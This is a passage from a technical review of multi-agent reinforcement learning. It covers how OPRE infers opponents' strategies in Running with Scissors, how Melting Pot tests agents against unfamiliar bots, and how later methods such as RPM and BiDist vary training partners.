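Here v lists a player's rocks, papers and scissors, v′ lists the opponent's, and ‖v‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. The matrix M contains 1 where the player's resource beats the opponent's, −1 where it loses and 0 where they are the same. Multiplied out, the central part is

v M v′ᵀ = rocks × (scissors′ − papers′) + papers × (rocks′ − scissors′) + scissors × (papers′ − rocks′)

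The opponent receives −r, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the opponent has picked up four rocks and holds (5, 1, 1). A player who has picked up four papers holds (1, 5, 1), and the sum is 0 + 20 − 4 = 16. Both norms are √27, so the reward is 100 × 16/27, or about 59. A player who has picked up one paper holds (1, 2, 1). The sum is 0 + 8 − 4 = 4, the norms are √6 and √27, and the reward is about 31. The player beats the opponent in both cases, but earns almost twice as much with four papers as with one.

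Committing to one item is also riskier. If the opponent holds (1, 1, 5), mostly scissors, the player with four extra papers loses 59 and the player with one extra loses 31. A player who has collected nothing gets 0 against any opponent.

Every resource loses to another, so no fixed choice works against all opponents. Agents that learn against each other can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A better strategy is to scout the field to find out what the opponent is collecting, then collect the resource that beats it. The opponent is usually out of sight, but a player can look for missing resources. For example, if a square that always starts with a rock is empty, someone has taken that rock.

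The 2020 paper also introduced RPS Arena, which has more players and allows several confrontations in an episode.

### Three mixtures

The hidden information, x′, consists of what the other players observe. The learning algorithm can read it once a game is over, much as a player can study a replay that shows both sides. OPRE compresses it into a category z, which has 16 possible values, and uses the categories in three equations:

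V(x, x′) = Σ q(z | x′) × c(x, z)

π(a | x, x′) = Σ q(z | x′) × η(a | x, z)

μ(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) × η(a | x, z)

Each sum runs over the categories, and x stands for what the agent itself has observed so far.

The first equation gives the value. The weight q(z | x′) is how strongly the hidden information belongs to category z, and c(x, z) is the return the agent can expect if it does. As an invented example, suppose there are only two categories, one representing opponents that collect rock and the other opponents that collect paper. An agent holding plenty of paper might expect a return of 40 against the first kind and 0 against the second. If the opponent is collecting rock and the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, the value is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 0, or 38. The network forms the categories itself, without labels, because they help it predict the return.

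The second equation uses the same weights to combine the options. Each option η is a complete policy for choosing actions and has the same category as one component of the value. In the example, the option for rock collectors might step towards paper with probability 0.9, and the option for paper collectors with probability 0.05. The combined policy then steps towards paper with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.86.

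An agent can't calculate this policy during a game because it can't see x′, so it acts with μ, which has the same options but replaces q with p, a guess based on its own observations. Before it has seen any gaps, p might be 0.5 for each category, and the agent would step towards paper with probability 0.475. If it then finds that rocks are missing and shifts p to 0.95 and 0.05, it acts exactly as the informed policy would.

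Unlike the options that Sutton and colleagues defined, these have no initiation sets or termination conditions. All 16 are always available, and their weights can change at every step. OPRE therefore avoids the problem that Liu and Jing measured, where an agent has to finish an option that has stopped being useful.

### What trains each part

OPRE trains on recorded games. Many copies of the agent play using μ, and a central program, the learner, receives the recordings. Only the learner has access to the hidden information.

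It first adjusts c and q so that V predicts the return. Two opponent situations that look quite different can share a category if they have the same consequences for the agent.

The options learn from the policy gradient of π, the informed policy. The recorded actions came from μ, so the learner applies the importance weight

w = π(a | x, x′) / μ(a | x)

It uses V-trace, which caps large weights. The options therefore learn as if someone who knew the opponent's situation had been choosing between them.

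The learner blocks this gradient from changing q. Without the block, a defeat caused by clumsy play could alter the categories as well as the options. Apart from the regularisers, q learns only from the errors in the value and from the third signal, a KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z | x′) × log[ q(z | x′) / p(z | x) ]

Reducing it trains p to infer the category from the agent's own observations. Reducing it also pulls q towards p, which should discourage categories that the agent cannot recognise during a game.

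Finally, the learner minimises three entropy terms:

H_T(q) − H_B(q) − H(π)

H_T is the entropy of q after averaging over the time steps of an episode, so a low value means the agent keeps to the same few categories throughout. H_B is the entropy after averaging over a whole batch of games, so a high value means the agent uses many categories across the batch. Suppose there are two categories and two episodes. If the agent uses one category throughout the first episode and the other throughout the second, H_T is 0 and H_B is ln 2, or 0.69, so H_T − H_B = −0.69. If it switches between the categories at every step in both episodes, both terms are 0.69 and cancel out. If it uses only the first category in both episodes, both terms are 0. The loss is lowest in the first case, where options are steady within an episode and varied across episodes. The third term, H(π), is the usual entropy bonus,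 applied to the informed policy.

Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledge that this training can introduce a bias. The options are trained with an informed chooser, but the agent's observations may not contain enough information to match that chooser's choices. This could matter for scouting, since a chooser that can already see the opponent's side gains little from it.

### Wrong strategy or poor execution

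An agent can lose because it collected scissors against rock, or because it correctly chose paper but tagged its opponent before collecting enough. In the first case, it may have collected the scissors well, and only the decision to collect them needs correcting. An ordinary policy has no separate parts for the decision and its execution, so the same update has to deal with both.

The invented example below shows how OPRE separates them. In both columns the opponent is collecting rock, so q puts 0.95 on the category whose option collects paper. The numbers in the last row multiply the usual update to the option that was mainly in control.

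| | Wrong strategy | Poor execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's guess p (rock collector, paper collector) | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Option mainly in control | Collect scissors | Collect paper |
| Mistake | Steps towards scissors | Tags too early |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 1.99 | 0 |
| Correction to that option | 0.06 | 0.95 |

The scissors option takes its step with probability 0.9, and the paper option would take the same step with probability 0.05. The step has probability 0.0925 under the informed policy and 0.815 under the policy that acted, so its importance weight is only 0.11. The scissors option contributes about half of the informed policy's probability, so its share of the correction is about 0.06. The KL divergence is large, so most of the learning goes into improving the guess. In the second column, the guess was already right, and nearly all of the correction goes to the paper option.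 The calculation assumes that both options are equally likely to tag.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also tried a variant called OPRE mix PG, which adds the policy gradient of μ to the options' training. That gradient alone would apply a correction of 0.99 to the scissors option in the first column, because that option almost entirely determined what the agent did. The variant improves the acting policy more directly, but it also changes options when the only mistake was using them against the wrong opponent.

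### Opponents the agents had never met

For the test, the researchers trained 14 bots separately from the agents. Twelve of them received an extra 10 points for each unit of an assigned resource and lost 5 for each unit of any other. Four specialised in rock, four in paper and four in scissors. The remaining two received no extra rewards.

In each run, six agents of the same design learned by playing one another. The researchers did five runs per design, which produced 30 agents of each. They had earlier tried training a single agent against exact copies of itself, but no design learned the game that way.

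The six agents play a zero-sum game against each other, so their average training return is always zero, however well they play. The generalisation gap is therefore the test return with its sign reversed, and only the games against the bots show what the agents have learned.

The two baselines were agents with memory but no options. One had a standard critic, while the other's critic also received the hidden information during training, as in MADDPG. Both baselines and both versions of OPRE could learn to beat the bots when they trained against them directly. In this easier task, OPRE mix PG did best in both games. In Running with Scissors, standard OPRE learned faster than the standard baseline at first but ended with a lower return.

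The order changed when the agents met the bots for the first time. Standard OPRE had the highest return. OPRE mix PG, which had been the best at exploiting known opponents, had about half as much, and both baselines scored barely above zero, the return expected by chance. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2019) suggested that the options in OPRE mix PG were less specialised because they also learned from games in which the agent had chosen the wrong option.

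Even standard OPRE earned much less than agents that had trained on the bots, with returns in single figures rather than in the tens. It earned less because its victories were smaller, though it still won most of the confrontations that it would have won after direct training. An agent that knows it will face a rock bot can collect only paper, and as much of it as possible, like the player who earned 59. OPRE agents had trained against opponents that might counter such a commitment, and they won by small margins, like the player who earned 31.

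The earlier version of the experiment gave similar results. OPRE's average return against unfamiliar bots was five times that of the standard baseline. The agent with the informed critic averaged zero, although it had been second best when it trained on the bots directly. It collected resources more or less at random and tagged its opponent at the first opportunity. Hidden information can thus improve an agent's training score without teaching it to respond to what it can see. In the 2020 experiment, the informed critic gave no advantage even in direct training.

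The 2019 paper also tested OPRE in Allelopathy, where agents eat two kinds of shrub and each kind slows the growth of the other. An agent earns more by specialising, but one kind is worth up to 256 points a bite and the other only up to 8. If every agent goes for the valuable shrub, the other kind crowds it out and everyone's return falls. When all the players were copies of one agent, OPRE reached a stable, high return, while the agent with the informed critic swung between about 6,000 and 12,000 points. Copies must divide the work within an episode because they all start with the same policy. In a training group of six, each agent could settle into a role over many episodes, and OPRE's advantage was smaller. After training in that group, OPRE also did best with unfamiliar specialists.

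### Where the advantage comes from

OPRE differs from an ordinary agent in several ways, so Vezhnevets and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time. They trained each variant in a group and tested it against the unfamiliar bots in Running with Scissors.

| Variant | What it tests |
|---|---|
| OPRE with the blocked gradient restored | Whether q should learn from the policy gradient |
| A mixture of options trained by the ordinary policy gradient | Whether having options is enough |
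| A baseline that also predicts the opponent's holdings | Whether learning about the opponent is enough |
| A baseline with OPRE's mixture in its critic only | Whether the value equation is enough without options |

All four variants performed much worse than the full OPRE agent. Training directly encouraged the third to infer what the opponent was carrying, but this information did not make it respond well enough to match OPRE, which builds its options around the categories it uses to predict the return.

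The researchers then held a tournament of about 20 million games among the bots and the 120 trained agents, 30 from each of the four main designs. The top 16 were all OPRE agents, including three of the mix PG variant. The table shows the average payoff to the design on the left against the design at the top.

| | OPRE | OPRE mix PG | Standard baseline | Informed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRE | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
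| OPRE mix PG | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Standard baseline | −0.53 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Informed critic | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

OPRE beat both baselines but lost very slightly to its variant. If these payoffs are in the game's reward units, where one good counter earns 59, the average differences between designs were tiny. The designs differed much more clearly in the test against the bots.

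Vezhnevets and colleagues also treated the choice of agent as a game and calculated a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no single agent can beat on average. The mixture contained four OPRE agents, two mix PG agents and one standard baseline. Such equilibria may not be unique, so the researchers considered the result encouraging but not proof of success.

A further analysis measured how far the best agents in each group exploited one another. This measure of diversity is zero if a single agent dominates and rises when different agents beat each other. OPRE groups were more diverse than baseline groups, which may help explain their success, since their members met more strategies in training. This also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Each design trained only with its own kind, so OPRE agents had better training opponents as well as a different design. Training a standard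 agent inside an OPRE group would show how much the opponents alone contribute.

To see what the options had learned, the researchers let a single option control one trained agent for a whole episode. They did this for all 16 options, with 100 episodes against each type of pure strategy. One option concentrated on scissors, another on rock and a third on paper. Three spent a lot of time watching the opponent, and one tended to tag. Some duplicated each other, so 16 was probably more than the game needed.

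A recorded game against a rock bot shows OPRE choosing between its options. The agent crosses the field while the bot collects rock. When the agent sees that rocks are missing, the weights of its options change abruptly, and it collects paper and tags the bot. It therefore learned to scout despite the possible bias in its training. This is one game, and the analysis of the options covers one agent, so other runs may have divided the strategies differently.

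### Limits of the test

OPRE needs the other players' observations during training. These are easy to get in a simulator and sometimes from replays, but a robot learning among strangers would not normally have them.

The bots are also a narrow test. Twelve of the 14 had learned to favour a single resource, so recognising which of three habits a bot had was enough to choose the right response to it. An opponent that scouts, feints or switches strategy would be harder. The bots also influenced the design somewhat, because Vezhnevets and colleagues tuned their agents in Running with Scissors by training and testing them directly against the bots. This tuning favoured agents that exploited the bots, not agents that generalised to them, but it means the test opponents were not entirely new to the researchers.

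The researchers designed both of the 2020 games, which suit OPRE well because they have a few distinct strategies, each with a clear counter, and the opponent's choice leaves visible traces. Allelopathy came from an earlier paper, though one of OPRE's creators co-wrote it.

Melting Pot, which uses OPRE as one of its reference agents, includes a later version of the game with a harder opponent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes this opponent as a "gullible" bot that scouts and tries to counter what it sees. The agent has to feint, for example by appearing to collect rock so that the bot goes for paper, then collecting scissors.

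*marl-jax* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2023) presented the first open-source implementation of OPRE and tested it on this version of the game. OPRE scored higher than an ordinary actor-critic agent in all five test scenarios. The difference was largest against the gullible bot, where OPRE scored 4.91 and the ordinary agent scored −7.10. Against a bot that always played paper, OPRE scored 13.52 and the ordinary agent scored 11.52, so the ordinary agent wasn't always close to chance.

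Mehta and colleagues found the opposite in a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. OPRE scored lower in all ten scenarios, averaging about 53 against 91. It also had a much lower return in training, 38.18 against 106.85, so the poor test scores aren't evidence of a specific failure to generalise.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports almost the reverse of other OPRE results. OPRE scored close to zero in all nine scenarios of a version of Running with Scissors with repeated confrontations, but had the highest overall score of the agents compared in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two studies used different versions of the games and different implementations, so neither settles which kind of game suits OPRE. But they show that OPRE's success in the original game does not reliably predict its performance,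 even in games closely based on it.

Cross and colleagues' agent did much better in the repeated game. It uses a language model to write down guesses about the opponent's strategy, keeps those that predict the opponent's next choices, and then plans a response. Like OPRE, it separates inferring a strategy from responding to it. It also had considerable help, since its prompts explained the rules and a separate program handled movement.

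### Predicting another agent's option

OPRE infers what kind of situation its opponent is in. A hierarchical agent could instead predict which option another agent will choose. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Opponent Modeling for Distributed Multi-agent Cooperation* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduces such an agent, HERO, for vehicles that have to change lanes without colliding. Its designers specified four options: keep lane, slow down, accelerate and change lane. Each vehicle first learned to carry out its options alone, then learned when to use them, with the help of a network that predicted the other vehicles' choices.

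HERO's prediction network learns from the options that other vehicles have already chosen, which HERO assumes every vehicle can observe. HERO starts with four behaviours that all the vehicles share, whereas OPRE has to discover its options. Sharing a fixed list makes the predictions easier to learn and interpret, but an unfamiliar vehicle might behave in ways that fit none of the four.

In 20 trials with small physical vehicles, HERO changed lanes successfully in 80% and had a collision rate of 20%. The two next-best methods each succeeded in 65%, only three fewer trials. The move from simulation to real vehicles tested HERO in new physical conditions. However, the vehicles had learned together, and Liang and colleagues reported no test with unfamiliar co-players, so their results can't show whether predicting options helps with such partners.

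Other recent agents have components that resemble OPRE's. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes HORIZON, an agent for a strategy game with fleets of spaceships. HORIZON weights four policies by its estimate of the opponent's type. The formula has the same form as OPRE's acting policy, but the researchers chose the four types in advance. Removing the component that weights the policies lowered HORIZON's share of matches won from 0.72 to 0.68, while removing its memory lowered it to 0.63.

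Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the reasoning behind OPRE's categories. They argue that the most useful thing to know about an opponent depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the most useful thing is the next move, while in chess, anticipating later positions also helps. Their agent learns four descriptions of its opponent and how much to rely on each. One captures whatever helps predict the agent's own future rewards, much as OPRE groups opponents by their effect on its return. Like OPRE, the agent needs data from its opponents only during training.

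Learning to model an opponent may make an agent easier to train, or it may help the trained agent respond. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, separated these effects in a game where two players with limited vision compete for food. Their agent predicts where its opponent is heading and represents this as a heat map over the grid. It kept an advantage over an agent without the map when both faced a food-seeking opponent that neither had met. The advantage disappeared against an opponent that could see everything and pursued the agent. That opponent is always heading for the agent, so predicting its destination adds little to what the agent already knows.

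Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the heat map after training. Where food was plentiful, the agent kept its advantage, which suggests that the map had mainly made training more stable. Where food was scarce, the agent relied on the map during play, especially when it could see less of the grid. A similar test of OPRE would fix the weights of its options after training, so that it could no longer respond to what it saw. The single-option experiment came close to this, but it was meant to describe each option and did not measure how much OPRE gains by choosing between them.

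## Melting Pot: held-out co-players in more than fifty games

OPRE's designers tested it mostly in their own games and against their own bots. A broader test needs many games and many kinds of unfamiliar co-player, but building a new test environment can take as much work as building a computer game. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind avoided most of this work by keeping each game the same and changing the other players. The suite had 21 games and about 85 tests in 2021. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests. In most of the games, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, though some games are purely competitive or purely cooperative.

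### The same world with different players

In Melting Pot, a game's substrate is its map, its objects and the rules for how everything moves and interacts. Agents may train in the substrate for any length of time and by any method, including methods that give the learning algorithm the other players' observations. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population, a set of bots that the agents never meet in training. CoinRun instead tested agents on new levels that contained no other learning agents.

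In the game Clean Up, for example, seven players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard. A nearby river fills with pollution, and the dirtier it gets, the more slowly the apples grow. Players must leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would prefer someone else to do it. In one scenario, three trained agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat, so the agents should only eat. In another, four agents play with three bots that never clean, so the agents must do all the cleaning. An agent that always eats will do well in the first scenario and badly in the second.

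The agents under test are the focal population. In resident mode, they outnumber the bots, and the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the agents, which may have to work out the bots' conventions and follow them. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the situation of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

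The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players:

R_focal = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ], summed over all players i

Here Rᵢ is player i's return, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and m is the number of focal players. Suppose the three focal players visiting the cleaners collect 30, 24 and 18 apples and each of the four bots collects 5. The score is (30 + 24 + 18)/3 = 24. Averaging over all seven players would give about 13, and in a purely competitive game that average would always be zero.

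The score doesn't depend on how the focal players divide their rewards. If one agent had taken all 72 apples, the score would still be 24. It also excludes any harm to the bots, so Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the bots' returns separately when a practical use is planned.

Each focal place goes to an agent drawn at random from the trained population, and the same agent can fill several places. This penalises a fixed division of labour. If seven agents learn Clean Up together and only one of them ever cleans, a scenario with four focal places will have no cleaner (6/7)⁴, or 54%, of the time. The 2021 suite also had a universalisation test, in which copies of one agent fill every place. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this test, which suggests that its agents had specialised.

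### Building the strangers

To make a bot, a designer decides how it should behave and can then reward it for any event the game's program records, such as a player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam. In a game about harvesting apples without exhausting them, a penalty for using the beam produced "pacifist" bots. The bots have an easier task than the agents under test, which must learn from pictures and the game's own rewards.

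When a behaviour is too complicated for one reward function, the designer trains a single network on several goals, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the bot for following the current one. During a test, a short hand-written program chooses the goal using if-then rules. The learned behaviours act as options, and the program acts as the higher-level policy. One Clean Up bot cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning, and a stricter version requires at least three.

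Scripted bots can also retaliate. In Coins, two players collect coins, and each player is assigned one of two colours. A player earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. One bot starts by collecting only its own colour. If its partner takes three of the bot's coins within 150 steps, the bot spends 75 steps going mainly for the partner's coins, even when this lowers its own reward. It then takes coins of any colour for another 75 steps before cooperating again.

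The bots also have to generalise, because they will meet agents that did not exist when they were trained. Designers therefore train them with other bots that are likely to resemble the agents under test, then watch each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

This check doesn't catch every problem. The "gullible" bot in Running with Scissors is supposed to lose only to agents that feint. Cross and colleagues found that the bot did not scout their agent effectively and often kept playing the same strategy. Their agent beat it without being designed to feint. A good score in a scenario therefore doesn't prove that an agent has the skill the scenario was meant to test.

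### How OPRE went from second to last

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues compared OPRE with two general-purpose actor-critic algorithms, the well-established A3C and the newer V-MPO, which had done well in single-player benchmarks. In each game, they trained one agent per player, for a billion steps each. V-MPO had the best average test score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. All three performed similarly in games of mixed interests, but V-MPO did better in competitive ones.

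Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger suite, with three training runs per game. This time ACB, a simple actor-critic method, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. ACB is the old A3C agent with an added component called PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets so that the agent learns equally well whether a game's rewards are large or small. Of the three agents, only V-MPO had used PopArt in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues think PopArt explains most of ACB's rise and probably V-MPO's earlier lead. Training ACB with and without PopArt on the same games would test this.

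OPRE also received PopArt and still came last. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that OPRE may have benefited less from it than ACB did, that the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE, or that a change in the computing setup may have affected the agents differently. They also mention a weakness in how they adapted OPRE to games with many players. OPRE forms its categories from the other players' observations and holdings, and the new version averaged these over all co-players, which loses important information. For example, one opponent with six rocks and another with six papers have the same average as two opponents with three of each, although the best responses may differ.

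They warn against judging any method by the ranking, because they tuned the agents on only some of the games and with a limited budget. For tuning, they used the returns of agents trained directly on the test scenarios rather than the generalisation scores, which favours settings that help an agent learn to exploit the bots. OPRE's poor result is unlikely to reflect bias against the method, since Vezhnevets led the work on OPRE and was also a lead author of the new report.

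All the agents scored close to random in the Running with Scissors games, including OPRE, whose designers had built it for an earlier version of the game. The near-zero OPRE scores that Cross and colleagues reported for nine two-player scenarios come from this experiment. Each game had only one opponent, so averaging over many opponents can't explain these scores.

Another result suggests that OPRE's design still had some value. When Agapiou and colleagues trained ACB agents directly against the bots in five of these nine scenarios, the agents did no better than random, while OPRE agents trained the same way did very well. OPRE could therefore learn to beat these bots by training against them, but what it learned from its own training group did not carry over. Mehta and colleagues' implementation did generalise to unfamiliar bots in their tests, so the outcome may also depend on the version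 of the game or the details of training.

Scores were also near random in the cooking games, where agents rarely discover the whole sequence of steps that produces a soup unless they get extra rewards for intermediate steps. Earlier Overcooked studies usually gave these rewards, but Agapiou and colleagues left them out so that every game had the same training procedure. In 2021, no agent had beaten random play in these games, even with its own training partners. Low test scores here therefore show that the agents never learned to cook, and don't measure how they cope with unfamiliar partners.

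### Faults in the normalised scores

Both studies rescaled returns before averaging them, much as Procgen does. In each scenario, the lowest return among the agents became 0 and the highest became 1. The researchers included two agents to set the ends of this scale. One acted at random and was expected to score lowest. The other, called an exploiter, trained directly on the scenario for up to a billion steps and was expected to score highest.

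In 16 of the scenarios in version 2.0, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Some bots are so strong that an untrained agent loses constantly and learns little. Agents that train in a group have an easier start because their opponents also begin untrained and improve at about the same rate. Exploiters also fail in games such as Clean Up because each one pursues its own reward when it needs to cooperate.

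A weak exploiter inflates the other agents' normalised scores. Suppose the random agent earns 2, the agent under test earns 8 and a competent exploiter would earn 50. The normalised score should be (8 − 2)/(50 − 2), or 0.125. If the exploiter gets stuck at 4, the agent under test becomes the best in the scenario and its score is 1. For the five Running with Scissors scenarios, which are among the 16, Agapiou and colleagues avoided this problem by using the OPRE exploiters instead.

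In one type of cooking scenario, where the partner is a skilled bot, the random agent did better than every other agent because it stayed out of the way while the others interfered. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' random agent similarly benefited from capable partners in Overcooked's Cramped Room. In these settings, the score rewards agents for doing no damage, so it is a poor measure of cooperation.

In Coins, the random agent was so bad that every other agent looked good. If both players take every coin they can reach, each collects about n coins and loses 2 for about half of the other's n coins, so each ends with roughly

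n − 2 × n/2 = 0

A random agent collects few coins while its partner takes many coins of the agent's colour, so the agent's return is very negative. Suppose it scores −100, an agent that takes every coin scores 0 and the best agent scores 5. The second agent's normalised score is then 100/105, or about 0.95, although it has learned nothing about cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play and confirmed that none had learned to cooperate.

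Procgen's normalisation avoids some of these problems because each game has fixed limits that do not depend on which agents are being compared. Fixed limits are harder to set in Melting Pot, where the best possible return depends on the bots.

### Agents that share their rewards

Both studies also trained "prosocial" versions of the agents, which received the group's average reward instead of their own. On average these did worse than the selfish versions, although one might expect them to generalise better in games where everyone gains from cooperation.

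Part of the reason is that they learned less. With seven players, an agent receives only 1/7 of the reward for each apple, whether it or another player eats it. This makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, and an agent that does little is still rewarded for what others do. The researchers left purely competitive games out of the comparison because the average reward in those games is always zero.

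Overfitting is another reason. In two games from 2021, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial OPRE and A3C agents scored about as well as the selfish ones in training but closer to random in the test. Every partner they had trained with was also prosocial, so they had learned only to cooperate, and bots that did not cooperate could exploit them.

Clean Up is the main exception, because in both studies only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than random. In the 2022 study, prosocial agents also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of the apple-harvesting game and Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result reverses part of the 2021 finding. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to adjust its balance between self-interest and cooperation to suit the situation.

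The choice of score also matters, because the focal per-capita return doesn't count what the bots earn. In 2021, the bots usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. For the carmaker, a fleet that earns slightly less but makes the roads better for other drivers might be the better product.

### Ranked policy memory

Agents that train together improve at the same time, so late in training they meet only skilled partners with similar habits. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tried to widen this range with a ranked policy memory, which saves the agents' policies throughout training and groups them into ranks by the return they earned. With a rank width of 1, for example, policies that earned 13.2 and 13.9 go into the same rank. At the start of half the training episodes, the method replaces each agent's policy with a saved one, picking a rank at random and then a policy within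 that rank.

The ranks prevent weak policies from dominating. In Stag Hunt, the memory ended up holding more than 600 policies that had earned very little reward, mostly from early in training. If the top rank held 20 policies, a uniform draw from those 20 and 600 weak ones would pick a top policy about 3% of the time. With 20 ranks, each rank is drawn 5% of the time, however many weak policies there are.

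Qiu and colleagues added RPM to MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents whose critic sees what all of them observe. They trained agents in six Melting Pot games for 200 million frames and tested them in one official scenario from each. RPM improved on plain MAPPO by about 402% on average. Qiu and colleagues (2023) put the gain at 818% in the abstract of the published version. Both percentages are hard to interpret because the baselines did poorly in several games, and a small improvement on a return close to zero can be a very large percentage.

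The table shows average test returns for different ranks in two games.

| | Pure Coordination | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| RPM, narrow ranks | 0.76 | 10.56 |
| 10 times wider | 0.40 | 10.00 |
| 50 times wider | 0.42 | 6.35 |
| 100 times wider (250 in Prisoner's Dilemma) | 0.36 | 4.24 |
| No ranks | 0.22 | 9.78 |

In Pure Coordination, where players earn a reward only if they have collected the same colour, the ranks made a large difference. In Prisoner's Dilemma, narrow ranks made little difference, and wide ranks were worse than none. Qiu and colleagues say it takes several attempts to find the right width for a game. These scores come from the test scenarios, so using them to choose the width would mean tuning on the test.

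One scenario per game is also too few to show that an agent adapts to its partners. In three of the six scenarios, the bots cooperate or give way whatever happens, so the best policy is to exploit them. An agent that always defects would do very well in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario without adapting to its partners at all. The same agent would do badly in the suite's other scenarios for that game in which the bots permanently stop cooperating after a single defection.

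RPM also had the best returns in the training games, so some of its advantage came from better learning in general. The choice of games is narrow, because five of the six use the same rules for collecting and comparing resources. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) later trained agents on the same six games.

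### Copies with opposite preferences

Old policies can only supply behaviour that the agents have already shown. If the agents have always preferred "dove", the cautious choice in the game Chicken, their past policies may include none that reliably plays "hawk", the aggressive choice. *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes BiDist, a method that creates such partners during training.

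In each round of training, a random selection of agents acts with the policy π_θ that is being trained. The rest act with a separate policy, π_φ, and play the part of strangers. Every five rounds, the method changes π_φ according to how far it is from the trained policy:

D = average of KL( π_θ(a | o) ‖ π_φ(a | o) ) over agents and observations o

The changes alternate between forward and reverse steps. A forward step reduces D, which makes π_φ a copy of the trained policy. The copy soon falls out of date as training continues, so it serves as an old policy, which avoids storing many of them. A reverse step increases D and pushes π_φ away from what the trained policy would do. Reverse steps use a learning rate 100 times smaller because a large push could produce partners that act nonsensically.

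The method increases the KL divergence D, instead of just making partners more random, because this can produce partners that prefer a different action from the trained policy. In a simplified example, suppose the trained policy plays dove with probability 0.9. A maximally random partner plays dove and hawk equally often, which gives a D of 0.37. A partner that plays dove with probability 0.2 has a D of 1.15, so reverse steps can continue past the even split until the partner prefers hawk. In Pure Coordination, increasing D gave better test results than raising the entropy, adding noise or using random policies. Without reverse steps, BiDist did only about as well as RPM.

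Feng and colleagues tested BiDist on the first five official scenarios in each of five games. For every scenario, they rescaled the returns so that the worst of six methods got 0 and the best got 1. The table gives the average for each game.

| Game | MAPPO | OPRE | RPM | BiDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Coop Mining | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
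| Coins | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

BiDist was best in 22 of the 25 scenarios. This is much broader evidence than one scenario per game, but the scale shows only the order of the methods and their relative distances. The worst method was nearly always RandNet, which passes the picture through a random layer and seems to have learned very little, so the others can look good by comparison without playing well. Coins had the same problem in Agapiou and colleagues' results, and a score of 0.99 in Coins doesn't show that BiDist learned to cooperate. Raw returns beside those of a random agent would be more informative.

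RPM did worse than plain MAPPO in three of the five games, so its large gains from 2022 did not carry over. Tuning may be part of the reason. Feng and colleagues used the original settings for every earlier method, but RPM depends on a rank width chosen for each game, and Qiu and colleagues had not chosen one for Coop Mining or Coins because they had not used those games.

The first five scenarios also leave out some of the hardest co-players. In the two-player version of Chicken, which Feng and colleagues used, these scenarios omit every partner that plays tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) and one that switches from dove to hawk partway through.

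Feng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on an agent's average test error. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit is proportional to δ, where every test situation lies within a distance δ of some training situation. The proof assumes that the agent makes no errors in training. It supports training with more varied partners, but it doesn't show that BiDist makes δ smaller. For that, the researchers rely on plots in which BiDist's joint actions spread more widely than those of RPM and MAPPO.

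### Guessing the strategy in words

RPM and BiDist prepare an agent for strangers by varying its training. Cross and colleagues' agent, Hypothetical Minds, has no training in the game and tries to identify each stranger during play. It scores each description of a player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", by how well it predicts that player's next choice. Each prediction changes the description's value V:

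V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent bases its plans on a description once V passes 0.7. If V starts at 0, correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so four in a row are enough. A single wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the agent looks for a better description. This lets it drop a theory quickly when an opponent changes strategy.

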